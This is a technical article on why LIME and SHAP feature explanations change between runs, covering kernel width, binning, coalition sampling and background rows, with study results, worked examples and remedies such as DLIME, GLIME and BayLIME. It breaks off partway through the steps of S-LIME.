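
Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees to distinguish malignant from benign tumours, using a dataset of 569 cases with 30 features. The forest was about 95% accurate on held-out cases. They ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 perturbations per run. Only three of the five features that LASSO selected stayed the same across runs, and the order of those three changed.

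They also measured the top-k overlap between 20 repeated runs for this forest and two other models. One was a mathematical function of five features with known slopes. The other was a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features.

| Leading features compared | Tumour forest | Known function | Sepsis network, patient 1 | Sepsis network, patient 2 |
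|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The tumour column shows where the near-ties are. The top two features were the same pair in every run, so an overlap of 0.61 for first place means that one of them led in 15 runs and the other in five. The top three were also the same set in every run, so an overlap of 0.66 for the top four means that only about 15% of pairs of runs agreed on the fourth feature. A tumour specialist who read a single explanation could not tell that the third feature was stable and the fourth was close to arbitrary.

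Because the function is known, we can check the cause. Near the test point, the slopes are about 18 for one feature, about 11 for two others, and 5.2 and 5.0 for the last two. Overlap drops only at two and four features, where the cutoff falls between features with nearly equal slopes. The features with slopes of 5.2 and 5.0 must have taken fourth place about equally often to produce an overlap of 0.79. LIME would need more than 1,000 perturbations to reliably detect the 4% difference between their slopes.

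The sepsis results are far worse, probably because 1,000 rows are very few for choosing among 600 features. Zhou and colleagues also doubt that a linear surrogate with a few features suits a recurrent network at all.

LIME is not always this unstable. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk cases, and the same five features came up consistently for both: juvenile felony count, number of prior offences, days in jail, race and age. In another experiment, with a text classifier, LIME picked the same three words from one document in all 100 runs. A likely explanation is that a wide gap separated the selected features from the rest, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure it.

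### The values that LIME converges to

More perturbations reduce the noise, and Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what remains when it is gone. Their theorem applies to the package's default procedure for tables, without the ridge penalty or feature selection, and to any model whose output is bounded. The fixed values that the coefficients approach depend on the model, the applicant's bins and LIME's settings, but not on the random seed. Their formula for these values simplifies to a difference between two averages:

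$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(x)\mid z_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(x)\mid z_j = 0\big]$$

The first term is the kernel-weighted average of the model's output over perturbations in the applicant's own bin for feature $j$, and the second is the same average over the rest. If the coefficient for savings is 0.06, the model's estimated risk averages 0.06 higher for perturbations with savings between 100 and 500 than for the others.

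Garreau and von Luxburg checked the formula on linear models with 10 and 20 features. They ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 perturbations per run, and the averages across runs matched the predicted values.

The theorem also gives a number of perturbations that guarantees a chosen accuracy, but this number is far too large to be a useful guide in practice. For ten features, a model that outputs probabilities, the default width and a total error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, it is more than $10^{20}$. The paper's experiments show that vastly fewer are needed. To find out whether 5,000 is enough, an analyst has to repeat the run and look at the spread of the results.

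### Why small kernel widths are so noisy

A smaller kernel width should make an explanation more local, because only perturbations very similar to the applicant count. The trouble is that LIME rarely generates any. For 16 features and 5,000 perturbations, the weights work out as follows:

| Kernel width | Weight of a typical perturbation | Expected total weight of all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (default) | 0.51 | 2,600 |
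| 1 | 0.0025 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000000004 | 0.0003 |

At a width of 0.5, the perturbations have almost no influence compared with the ridge penalty, whose strength is still 1, so the penalty pushes every coefficient close to zero. The remaining pattern comes from the few rows that happened to land unusually near the applicant, and those rows will be different in the next run. Garreau and von Luxburg also warn that convergence is poor for widths below 1, particularly with more than about ten features.

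Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, studied this problem in images, where LIME's features are *superpixels*, patches of similar pixels that it hides or leaves visible. By their formula, with 20 superpixels and a width of 0.25, a perturbation that hides one superpixel gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one that hides half of them gets about $10^{-70}$. They explained 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. At this width, the overlap between the top 20 superpixels from different seeds was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 perturbations. Giving all perturbations equal weight made the explanations considerably more stable. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because perturbations with almost no weight provide too little information to determine the coefficients.

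These figures may overstate the problem for people who use the package with its default settings. The formula in *GLIME* measures distance by the number of hidden superpixels, but the package's documentation lists the default for images as cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows. With cosine distance and the kernel formula that Mardaoui and Garreau use, an image with half its superpixels hidden would keep a weight of about 0.5.

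More recent results for images are better. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with an average Kendall's W of 0.889 for the ten most important superpixels, far above the chance level of 0.1. However, the experiment kept each image's division into superpixels fixed. The LIME package normally picks a random seed for that step too, so an ordinary rerun could divide the image differently.

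### How the kernel width changes the answer

Even with unlimited perturbations, the kernel width can affect the result, but only when features interact. If the model is *additive*, meaning that its output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, a feature's limiting coefficient is its average contribution in the applicant's bin minus its average in the other bins, whatever the width.

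Suppose a model has two features, savings and income. Being in the applicant's savings bin lowers the estimated risk by 0.1 when income is also in the applicant's bin, and raises it by 0.1 otherwise. The LIME coefficient for savings is a weighted average of these two effects. With a kernel width of 0.5, most of the weight goes to perturbations that share the applicant's income bin, and the coefficient is −0.04. With the default width of 1.06, the other three income bins together get more weight than the applicant's own, and the coefficient is +0.03. The applicant's savings therefore appear to lower her risk at the narrower width and raise it at the default. Both coefficients are correct averages, but over different mixtures of real and hypothetical applicants.

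In a real text explanation, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2; the package's default is 0.25. A document that has lost half its distinct words gets a weight of 0.014 at a width of 0.1 and 0.50 at the default, so the wider kernel gives much more influence to heavily cut versions of the text. Garreau and von Luxburg also saw a coefficient change sign with the width in a model of wine data.

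They recommend a large width for tables and consider the default satisfactory because it avoids the range where coefficients shrink to nothing or behave erratically. But a large width makes the explanation less local, so it can miss the features that matter near the input. Zhang and colleagues showed this with artificial data that had eight features. A decision tree split the data into six regions using three of the features, and in each region three features determined the outcome. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that defined the split instead of those that mattered locally. In one case, the researchers made LIME draw its perturbations ten times closer to the input, and it recovered the right local features.

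Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width for text, and the problem is still open for tables. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) list several limitations of LIME, including its variation between runs and the choice of width, especially with many features.

### How the bins change the answer

For a linear model, the kernel width has no effect on the limiting coefficients, but the bins do. Take a feature $x$ spread evenly between −10 and 10, in a model whose output rises by 1 whenever $x$ rises by 1. With four bins, the average values of $x$ in the bins are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An applicant with $x = 0.1$ falls in the third bin, and the coefficient is that bin's average minus the average of the other three:

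$$2.5 - \frac{-7.5-2.5+7.5}{3} = 3.33$$

If $x$ were −0.1, the applicant would be in the second bin and the coefficient would be −3.33. The model's output differs by only 0.2 between the two applicants, but LIME's coefficient changes sign. SHAP's scores would also have opposite signs, but they would be 0.1 and −0.1, since the Shapley value for a linear model is the slope times the difference between $x$ and its average.

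By contrast, two applicants in the same bin, with $x = 0.1$ and $x = 4.9$, get the same coefficient of 3.33, although the feature adds almost nothing to the first applicant's output and 4.9 to the second's. On the wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg explained two different wines from the same bins and could not tell the explanations apart after allowing for sampling noise.

With five bins instead of four, the averages become −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and both $x = 0.1$ and $x = -0.1$ fall in the middle bin. The average of the other four bins is zero, so the coefficient is zero too, however steep the model's slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in a linear model with ten features, where switching from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

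Narrower bins track the applicant's actual values more closely, and the package offers ten bins as an option. But with ten bins, only a tenth of the perturbations land in the applicant's bin, compared with a quarter when there are four. If the surrogate fits equally well, the standard error of each coefficient rises by about 44%, and LIME needs roughly twice as many perturbations to compensate. More perturbations reduce this noise, but they don't remove the effect of choosing four bins or five. Even with a million perturbations, LIME would give a coefficient of 3.33 in one case and zero in the other, and reruns with the same setting would reproduce the same coefficient.

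## Why does SHAP change between runs if the Shapley value is unique?

SHAP's scores can change between runs for two reasons. KernelSHAP usually evaluates only a random sample of coalitions, so its scores contain some estimation error. Many analysts also draw new background rows for each run, and a Shapley value is unique only for a given set of rows. Evaluating every coalition removes the estimation error, but the scores can still change if the background rows do.

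### Shapley values as a regression

KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does. Each coalition becomes a row of ones and zeros, and the surrogate predicts $v(S)$ by adding up the scores of the features that are present. For $d$ features, the regression finds the scores $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Big(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i=v(F)-v(\emptyset)$$

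The sum leaves out the empty coalition and the full set $F$. Those two enter through the constraint, which forces the scores to add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. The weights come from the *Shapley kernel*:

$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and no penalty term, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME's weights fall with distance from the applicant, but the Shapley kernel is symmetric: a coalition with one feature present has the same weight as a coalition with one feature absent. Middle-sized coalitions have the least weight. With the 16 features in Alice's dataset, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.0625 and a coalition of eight about 0.000018.

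With three features, the six coalitions in the sum all weigh the same, and the regression has a simple solution. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, derive it for a regression that uses only coalitions with one feature present or one absent, which here is all of them. Average what each feature adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last, then shift every score by the same amount until the total is right. In the example from the first section, that works out as follows:

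| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds when first | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Adds when last | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.625 |
| After the shift | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.067 | 0.600 |

The last row matches the Shapley values that came from averaging over all six orders.

### What sampling does to the scores

With many features, KernelSHAP fits the same regression to a sample of coalitions. Suppose the sample in the three-feature example contained only the coalitions A and AC. The output rises by 0.20 when only A is present and by 0.25 when A and C are, so A gets 0.20 and C gets 0.05. The constraint leaves 0.35 for B, the largest value of the three. If the sample contained only the coalitions B and C, B would get 0.15, C would get 0.05, and A would get the largest value, 0.40.

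Both sets of scores add up to 0.60. KernelSHAP always evaluates the empty and full coalitions, so the total is correct in every run, even if it is divided badly among the features. Checking that the scores add up to the prediction therefore doesn't show whether the individual scores are correct.

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, split the error from this sampling into *bias*, the gap between the average of many runs and the true Shapley values, and *variance*, the scatter of single runs around their average. For one prediction from census data, they ran the estimator 250 times and found that almost all the error was variance. They also explained 100 cases from each of three datasets, 100 times per case, with 256 sampled coalitions per run. The bias was zero to four decimal places on all three datasets, and the variance, summed over the features, was between 0.0002 and 0.0007.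 A variance of 0.0007 means a typical run lies about 0.026 from the average run in Euclidean distance.

Nobody has proved that KernelSHAP is unbiased, because the same random sample enters its formula in two places and the terms are hard to separate. Covert and Lee built a provably unbiased version, but to reach the same accuracy it needed about 24 times as many samples as ordinary KernelSHAP on a bank marketing dataset and over 1,200 times as many on German credit data. Ordinary KernelSHAP needs fewer samples because it fits the sampled coalitions directly. If the features did not interact, $v$ would be an exact sum of separate contributions, and any sample large enough to determine the coefficients would give the exact Shapley values. The unbiased version would still be noisy, because it relies on an average that varies with the sample.

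The variance of KernelSHAP's estimates falls in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of sampled coalitions $n$ grows, so halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions. Covert and Lee proved this rate only for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP. For ordinary KernelSHAP, they found that the variance times $n$ stayed roughly constant as $n$ grew, on several predictions and three datasets.

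The SHAP package uses a somewhat better sampling method than this analysis assumes. According to Kelodjou and colleagues, it starts with the coalitions that have only one feature present or only one absent, then moves on to those with two, and so on. It includes every coalition in a group if the budget allows and the group carries enough weight, then draws at random from the rest. So a budget of 1,024 coalitions for Alice would cover all 32 coalitions in the first group and all 240 in the second, which together carry about half the total weight. The remaining 752 draws would have to represent more than 65,000 coalitions, and each run would draw different ones.

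Kelodjou and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one case from a dry bean dataset with 16 features. They allowed 200 coalitions per run and kept four features in each explanation. The Jaccard index for the selected features was 0.74. It rose to 1 when they used only complete groups of coalitions and drew none at random, which confirms that the sampling had caused the variation.

### How many samples it takes to find the leading feature

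Small errors matter most when two features are close. The effect is easiest to calculate for an older estimator that samples orders of arrival and averages what each feature adds. These are the six orders from the three-feature example:

| Order | A adds | B adds | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
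| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Whichever of A and B is added later gets the larger attribution, because it is credited with the extra output that the two produce together. B is added later in three of the six orders, so an explanation based on a single random order would rank B above A half the time, even though A's true Shapley value is higher.

The difference between A and B has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.185. Averaging $n$ independent orders divides that standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the chance that B wrongly leads is approximately

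$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05\sqrt{n}}{0.185}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation is poor for one order, where the exact answer is 50%, but good enough for larger samples.

| Orders sampled | Chance that B wrongly leads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | about 20% |
| 37 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 0.3% |

If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.05 with the same spread, reaching 5% would take about 925 orders. Sampling is unnecessary with three features, which have only six possible orders, but 16 features have about 21 trillion.

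Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer model evaluations for similar accuracy than estimating each feature's score separately, because every coalition helps to estimate all the scores at once. Features with nearly equal scores can still change order between runs, because KernelSHAP's error also shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

### New background rows change the correct answer

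Changing the background rows can alter the scores even when no features interact. In a linear model with coefficient $w_i$ on feature $i$, for instance, the score is

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar z_i)$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average over the background rows. With $K$ rows drawn at random, that average has a standard error of $\sigma_i/\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the feature's standard deviation in the population. The score inherits an error of $|w_i|\sigma_i/\sqrt{K}$.

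Suppose savings and income are independent, their scores are 0.06 and 0.05 when the whole training set is the background, and the contribution of each, $w_i x_i$, has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the population.

| Background rows | Standard error of each score | Runs that put income ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 24% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 1,600 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |

With 100 background rows, two runs would rank the two features' importance differently 36% of the time. Sampling more coalitions would not help, because each run already gives the exact Shapley values for its own background rows.

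An example in the *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how much SHAP scores depend on the population from which the background rows are drawn. The model adds up four features, whose values for the input are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the background is a single row of zeros, the formula gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 background rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, the scores were −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Every sign changed, and the feature that had mattered most now mattered least. Both explanations are correct because each compares the input with a different background.

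These scores also contain noise from drawing the rows. With unlimited uniform rows, each feature would average 5 and the scores would be −4, −3, −2 and −1. The actual scores differed from these by 0.07 to 0.34, which is consistent with the standard error of 0.29 that the formula gives for 100 rows.

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured this noise using hospital records from about 45,000 intensive-care admissions. They trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die and explained it with DeepExplainer, a SHAP method that works through the network's layers instead of sampling coalitions. They then drew 100 new sets of background rows at each of several sizes. When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the scores for age, summed over the explained patients, fell from 153 to 11. If variance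 falls as $1/K$, it should drop tenfold over that range. Across the 21 variables, the drop was between fivefold and 23-fold.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by total importance over more than 13,000 patients. Even these rankings changed with the background, especially in the middle. They split each ranking into quarters and compared each quarter between draws. With 100 background rows, the average overlap was 0.90 for the top quarter and 0.79 for the second. A single patient's ranking would probably vary more, because the overall ranking averages over thousands of people. The study covers only one dataset and one network, and it did not identify a background size that was large enough.

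### How often the leading reason changes

Alice's case comes from the largest test of SHAP's run-to-run stability, by Hwang and colleagues. They used four datasets: German Credit, with 988 loan applicants; Diabetes, with 392 patients; ACS Income, with about 46,000 people from a US survey; and Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers. On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a set of boosted trees (XGBoost), a plain neural network and the FT-Transformer, a transformer adapted to tables. They explained every test case five times, usually with 100 new background rows per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

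The transformer gave these results with KernelSHAP and randomly drawn rows:

| Dataset | Run pairs with different leading features | Cases where five runs did not all agree on the leader | Run pairs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

On ACS Income, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs. In all four datasets, the share of pairs whose Euclidean distance exceeded the randomised baseline rounded to zero, though that baseline is lenient. For two thirds of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the feature named as the main reason changed at least once in five runs, but a distance-based check would have detected no problem.

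The 10 features in that dataset make 1,024 coalitions, and Hwang and colleagues allowed KernelSHAP exactly 1,024, so it did not need to sample them. This makes it fairly clear that the disagreement came from the new background rows, which is why using more of them helped. The share of pairs with different top threes fell from 49% at 100 rows to 19% at 1,600, though the improvement was not steady in every configuration. Using all 36,000 training rows would make the background identical in each run, but it would take nearly 37 million model evaluations per borrower.

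Diabetes has few enough features and training rows to use both remedies at once. With every coalition listed and all 313 training rows as background, the share of pairs beyond the baseline rounded to zero on every measure. German Credit has 16 features, so KernelSHAP had to sample coalitions regardless of the background. Even with all 790 training rows as background, for the two neural networks, the top three features differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs under three of the four ways of choosing rows. The background was the same in every run, so coalition sampling is the likely cause.

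Choosing the 100 rows more carefully made a limited difference. Hwang and colleagues tried taking equal numbers of rows from five bands of predicted risk, and also *Compress Then Explain* (CTE), which selects a subset meant to resemble the full dataset. CTE cut the disagreement about the transformer's leading feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%, but it did slightly worse than random rows on German Credit and Diabetes. Across the five models and these three ways of choosing rows, the top three features on Give Me Some Credit differed in 10% to 65% of pairs.

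They also checked whether the problem was limited to KernelSHAP or to datasets with few features. PermutationSHAP, which samples the orders in which features arrive, showed a similar pattern. On Diabetes, they tried a value function that accounts for dependence between features, and the leading feature still differed in 5% to 6% of pairs, compared with 7% to 9% for the usual value function. The estimators for the two value functions ran with different settings, so the comparison doesn't show which value function is more stable.

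A dataset on irregular heartbeats has 278 features, so 1,024 coalitions are a tiny fraction of those possible. Hwang and colleagues limited each explanation to ten features. The sets of ten from two runs on the same patient had a Jaccard index of only about 0.35, and the runs disagreed about the leading feature in 34% to 38% of pairs. Both sources of randomness were present, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

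### Why confident predictions can have unstable explanations

It would be natural to expect stable reasons when the model is sure of its answer. Alice's case shows why this can fail. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk, against roughly 30% of applicants who actually were. Her scores therefore had to add up to something like 0.64, but no feature dominated. An even split over 16 features would give each of them 0.04, and her leading features were not far above that:

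| Feature | Median score in five runs | Range | Runs with the feature in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 |

The ranges are wider than the gaps between the medians, so the ranking depended largely on chance. Existing credit lines had a median score close to zero, yet they ranked second in one run. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs.

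Alice is an extreme case. When Hwang and colleagues generated sets of five noisy rankings from their Mallows reference model, only 0.2% of the sets disagreed as much as hers did, while 68% disagreed as much as those of the median German Credit applicant. For that median applicant, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Most applicants in this dataset would therefore get much the same reasons from a second run, but someone who sees a single explanation can't tell whether theirs is as unstable as Alice's.

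Hwang and colleagues counted a prediction as certain if its probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and as uncertain if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. Across all the cases, explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more. But many certain predictions also had rankings that varied at least as much as the baseline. On Give Me Some Credit, the explanations for several models were less stable for certain predictions than for uncertain ones.

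The likely reason is that most borrowers there are safe. Only 6.7% had serious payment trouble, so a borrower with an estimated risk of 2% is close to the average. The scores must sum to only about −0.05 across ten features, and if most of them are tiny, an error of a few thousandths can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues consider such closely spaced scores a plausible explanation, but say they cannot confirm it from their data. They also cannot show that the rarity of defaults is the cause.

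### Rerunning SHAP compared with retraining the model

An auditor who finds that an applicant's reasons have changed may suspect that the bank changed its model. Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of changing the explanation's seed while keeping the trained model with the effect of changing the seed used for training.

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, which makes sense because models trained on a few hundred rows can differ a lot. On the two large datasets, rerunning SHAP changed them more. A bank's data would be closer to the large datasets, so if its explanations change, the cause may well be the explanation procedure rather than the model.

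Hwang and colleagues note that the comparison does not isolate every source of randomness inside the explainer or prove that dataset size causes the difference. Explanations often varied more for the neural networks than for the tree models, but this too depended on the dataset and on which seed changed.

### Backgrounds that repeat well but give different reasons

The SHAP documentation recommends using the whole training set as background for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference value or a k-means summary, which groups similar rows into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. Reruns agree better with each other when they use a k-means summary, because k-means finds similar centres each time.

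Hwang and colleagues also explained the same cases with the full training set as background and used those explanations as a reference. On Give Me Some Credit, the k-means explanations were on average 0.026 to 0.051 away from the reference, depending on the model, while those based on random rows were 0.006 to 0.010 away. With the decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons for k-means and 6% for random rows. An analyst who reran SHAP a few times with each background and chose the more stable one would have picked k-means, even though its explanations were further from the reference.

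Replacing a cluster with its centre can change $v$ unless the model is linear, because it averages the inputs before running the model instead of averaging the outputs afterwards. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the risk of anyone with savings below 100, and half of a cluster has no savings while the other half has 300. The model adds 0.25 on average across these people, but it adds nothing at the centre, where savings are 150.

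Hwang and colleagues do not call the k-means explanations wrong, since a summarised background defines a different question with its own correct answer. They also found that, for some neural networks, the runs with a sampled background did not reproduce the same prediction as the runs with the full one. The largest gap was 0.216, for the transformer on Give Me Some Credit. The distances for those networks may therefore not be due to the background alone. The tree models did not have this problem, so the decision tree's 89% is the most trustworthy of these figures.

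### When SHAP gives the same answer every time

SHAP is repeatable, apart from rounding, if the model and the background rows are fixed and the software evaluates every coalition. By default, the package evaluates at most 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature. That limit covers every coalition for up to 11 features, but 12 features have about twice as many coalitions as it allows. ModelOriented (2025), which develops an R version of KernelSHAP, evaluates every coalition by default for up to eight features and advises against doing so for more than ten. With 100 background rows, evaluating every coalition takes 25,400 model runs per case for eight features and 102,200 for ten.

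Models built from decision trees have a shortcut called TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values without going through the coalitions one by one. It compares the applicant with one background row at a time and finds every leaf of the tree that some mixture of the two rows could reach. To reach a given leaf, $a$ features must have the applicant's values and $b$ features must have the background row's values. If the leaf's output is $w$, each of the $a$ features gains, and each of the $b$ features loses, the following amounts:

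$$\text{gain}=w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\qquad\qquad \text{loss}=w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

Suppose a leaf with an output of 0.9 can be reached only with the applicant's savings and the background row's income. The leaf adds 0.45 to the attribution for savings and subtracts 0.45 from the attribution for income. Adding these amounts over all leaves and trees, and averaging over the background rows, gives the Shapley values. Nothing in the calculation is random, so a bank that uses several hundred trees can reproduce its explanations exactly if it keeps its background rows.

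TreeSHAP would not have helped with the tree models on Give Me Some Credit, though. KernelSHAP was already listing every coalition there, and an exact method that used the same newly drawn background rows would have produced the same disagreements. (A variant of TreeSHAP avoids background rows by using the number of training cases that passed through each branch, but that is another value function.)

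Where sampling is unavoidable, a fixed seed makes results reproducible only if it controls every random step. The SHAP documentation describes KernelSHAP's seed parameter as a "seed for reproducibility". Hwang and colleagues found that when KernelSHAP samples coalitions, their coalition-level seed did not control all of its internal randomness. Until September 2025, the seed in the R version did not cover the random choice of background rows. An analyst can detect either problem by running the code twice with the same seed and comparing the output.

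The software version also belongs in the record. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP package has kept only ten features in a KernelSHAP explanation by default, while earlier versions used a different selection rule. In July 2025, ModelOriented corrected a mistake in how the R version calculated the kernel weights. The correction typically had a very small effect on scores, and no effect for models in which features interact only in pairs. But even a very small change could alter an applicant's list of reasons if the third and fourth are almost tied.

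## Can better sampling make explanations repeatable?

Better sampling can remove most of the noise that random perturbations and coalitions cause, though it usually takes more model runs. It can't separate features that are exactly tied, and better coalition sampling doesn't reduce the noise from SHAP's background rows. Some remedies reduce the noise and others measure it. A fixed seed only hides it, because each run repeats the same random draws.

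### What a fixed seed hides

Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable without extra computation, but the repeated explanation can be wrong. With 5,000 perturbations, LIME put the two features with true coefficients of 0.06 and 0.05 in the wrong order in 14% of runs. About one seed in seven would therefore produce the wrong order, and every rerun with that seed would repeat the error.

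An analyst can also pick a seed for the result it gives. Someone who preferred the wrong order and tried ten seeds would have a 78% chance of finding one that produced it, and the explanation would then pass any test of reproducibility. Choosing the seed before seeing any results prevents this, but running several seeds and reporting the spread is better because it also shows which features are close in importance.

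### Changing where LIME samples

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, replaces LIME's random perturbations with real training data. It groups the training rows into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the applicant, and fits the surrogate to the rows in it. Reruns give the same explanation because no step is random. Using real rows also means the model never has to score impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with a thirty-year credit history.

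DLIME's drawback is that an analyst can't generate more rows when the cluster is small. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) warns that DLIME may approximate the model badly in regions with few training points. A surrogate fitted to 40 rows can be far from the model, and rerunning DLIME wouldn't reveal the error because it would produce the same surrogate. Zhou and colleagues add that DLIME needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

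LIME samples widely and gives distant perturbations tiny weights. GLIME, from Tan and colleagues, also samples at random, but near the input. With 16 features and a kernel width of 0.5, LIME's 5,000 perturbations had a combined weight of 0.0003. Sampling in proportion to the weights would keep each feature in the applicant's own bin 71% of the time instead of 25%, and all 5,000 perturbations would get full weight. The coefficients would approach the same values as those of LIME without its ridge penalty, so GLIME reduces the noise but doesn't settle which kernel width to use.

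In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, published in June 2026, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene varied both the surrogate and the sampling distribution. They explained four classifiers of network attacks, using a linear model, a decision tree or a random forest as the surrogate and five perturbation distributions. They ran each combination 30 times on three inputs, with 5,000 perturbations per run. With a decision tree as the surrogate, the top-10 overlap was 0.99 for a nearest-neighbour classifier under Pareto sampling, but 0.71 for a decision-tree classifier under Gaussian sampling.

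They also measured fidelity with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It was close to 1 for many of the decision-tree surrogates and as low as 0.05 for a linear one. The trees' scores may be inflated, because a deep tree can memorise 5,000 perturbations. A perfect score on the rows used to fit it would then be weak evidence that it matches the model on other rows nearby. The usual importance scores from a tree also have no sign, so an applicant would not learn whether her savings had counted for or against her.

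### Wider kernels and prior knowledge

A wider kernel makes LIME more stable but less local. When Visani and colleagues widened the kernel on a curve with one input, the Coefficients Stability Index rose and $R^2$ fell. OptiLIME lets the analyst set a target for $R^2$, such as 0.9, and searches for the largest width that meets it. In the example, the search tried 20 random widths and 40 refinements, so one explanation took at least 60 runs of LIME.

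The OptiLIME paper applied the method to a model of the risk of death, trained on a health survey of 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old but by only 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. OptiLIME had chosen a different kernel width for each person, so some of this difference could come from that setting.

Zhou and colleagues object that choosing a width does not make explanations more stable at any given width. The search is also random, so two runs may choose slightly different widths. OptiLIME is most useful when it fails, because a linear surrogate probably can't explain a prediction well if only a very narrow kernel reaches the target and the coefficients there are unstable.

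BayLIME is meant for cases where more perturbations are too expensive. Zhao and colleagues explained why an image classifier had labelled a photograph as a Bernese mountain dog. A limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 perturbations, and three runs gave three noticeably different explanations. BayLIME combines the sampled estimate with a prior estimate of each coefficient. With one feature and equally weighted perturbations, the result is approximately

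$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate and $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ perturbations, each with weight $w$. The parameter $\alpha$ reflects how closely the model's outputs follow a straight line, and the prior counts as $\lambda$ data points.

If the two parts have equal weight, the coefficient's standard deviation between runs halves. Achieving that without the prior would take four times as many perturbations. But if the prior is wrong by 0.04, the result will be wrong by 0.02 on average, however many times the analyst repeats the run. A prior of zero for every feature wouldn't help with rankings in this simple case, because it shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion.

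The benefit therefore depends on good prior information. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking it from explanations of similar inputs, from other explanation methods or from tests of the model. If the prior comes from another sampled explanation, the analyst has to save that explanation, or the prior will vary between runs too.

### S-LIME: sampling until the order is clear

S-LIME works out how many perturbations an explanation needs. LASSO selects features one at a time, and S-LIME adds a statistical test to each selection:

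1. Generate an initial set of $n$ perturbations, run the model on them and weight them as LIME does.
2. Find the two remaining features that correlate most strongly with the residual.
3. Estimate the probability $p$ that their order would reverse in a new run of the same size.
4. If $p$ is no more than a chosen limit $\alpha$, accept the leading feature and go on to the next selection.
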